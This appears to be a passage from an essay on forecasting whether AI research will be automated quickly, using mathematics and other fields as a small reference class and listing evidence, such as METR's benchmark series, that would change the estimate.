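A reference class with one member gives little evidence about frequencies. Suppose that some unknown fraction of fields whose results are easy to check are automated quickly, and that every fraction from 0 to 1 seems equally likely before we look at any of them. After one success, the best estimate of the probability that the next field is automated quickly is 2/3, but the 95% interval for the fraction runs from 16% to 99%.

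Adding cases helps only a little. If board games, video games, mathematics and the search for security flaws count as successes and METR's optimization series counts as a failure, the estimate becomes 5/7, or 71%, with an interval of 36% to 96%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the cases are not independent. The same language models work on both mathematics and security flaws, for example. The sample also favors successes, because people remember fields in which AI did well.

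Timing is even less certain. AlphaProof's silver medal and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis were 28 months apart. If one standard deviation of variation between fields doubles or halves such a period, the 95% prediction interval for a second field runs from about four months to 16 years. The calculation also needs a starting point, and there is no agreement on which result in AI research corresponds to an olympiad medal.

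A single case is more useful for testing explanations, provided that they make different predictions. But mathematics would have progressed quickly if the ease of checking proofs was decisive, and also if models simply became better at reasoning, so the speed of progress alone can't distinguish these explanations. The record does refute the claim that language models can't produce results beyond those of human experts, which was still a reasonable argument for doubting automated AI research in 2025.

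New evidence could give the comparison with mathematics more or less weight:

- If METR's speedrun and software series accelerate on fixed hardware, the third premise becomes much more credible. If they remain flat through 2027 while companies spend heavily on them, cheap checks matter less than the argument requires.
- If AI's share of research work keeps rising but models improve no faster, some other part of the work is the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing this share, along with how the company divides its compute.
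- If a company doubles its AI labour while its research compute stays the same, the resulting change in progress would show how far labour can replace experiments.
- If small trials keep predicting which methods work at full scale, AI research has a cheaper verifier than the price of a pretraining run suggests.
- If AI quickly automates a field with slow, ambiguous feedback, such as experimental biology, checking was probably not what made mathematics special.

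That last result would make mathematics a worse reference class and would make automated AI research more likely, because the forecast would no longer depend on finding a verifier.
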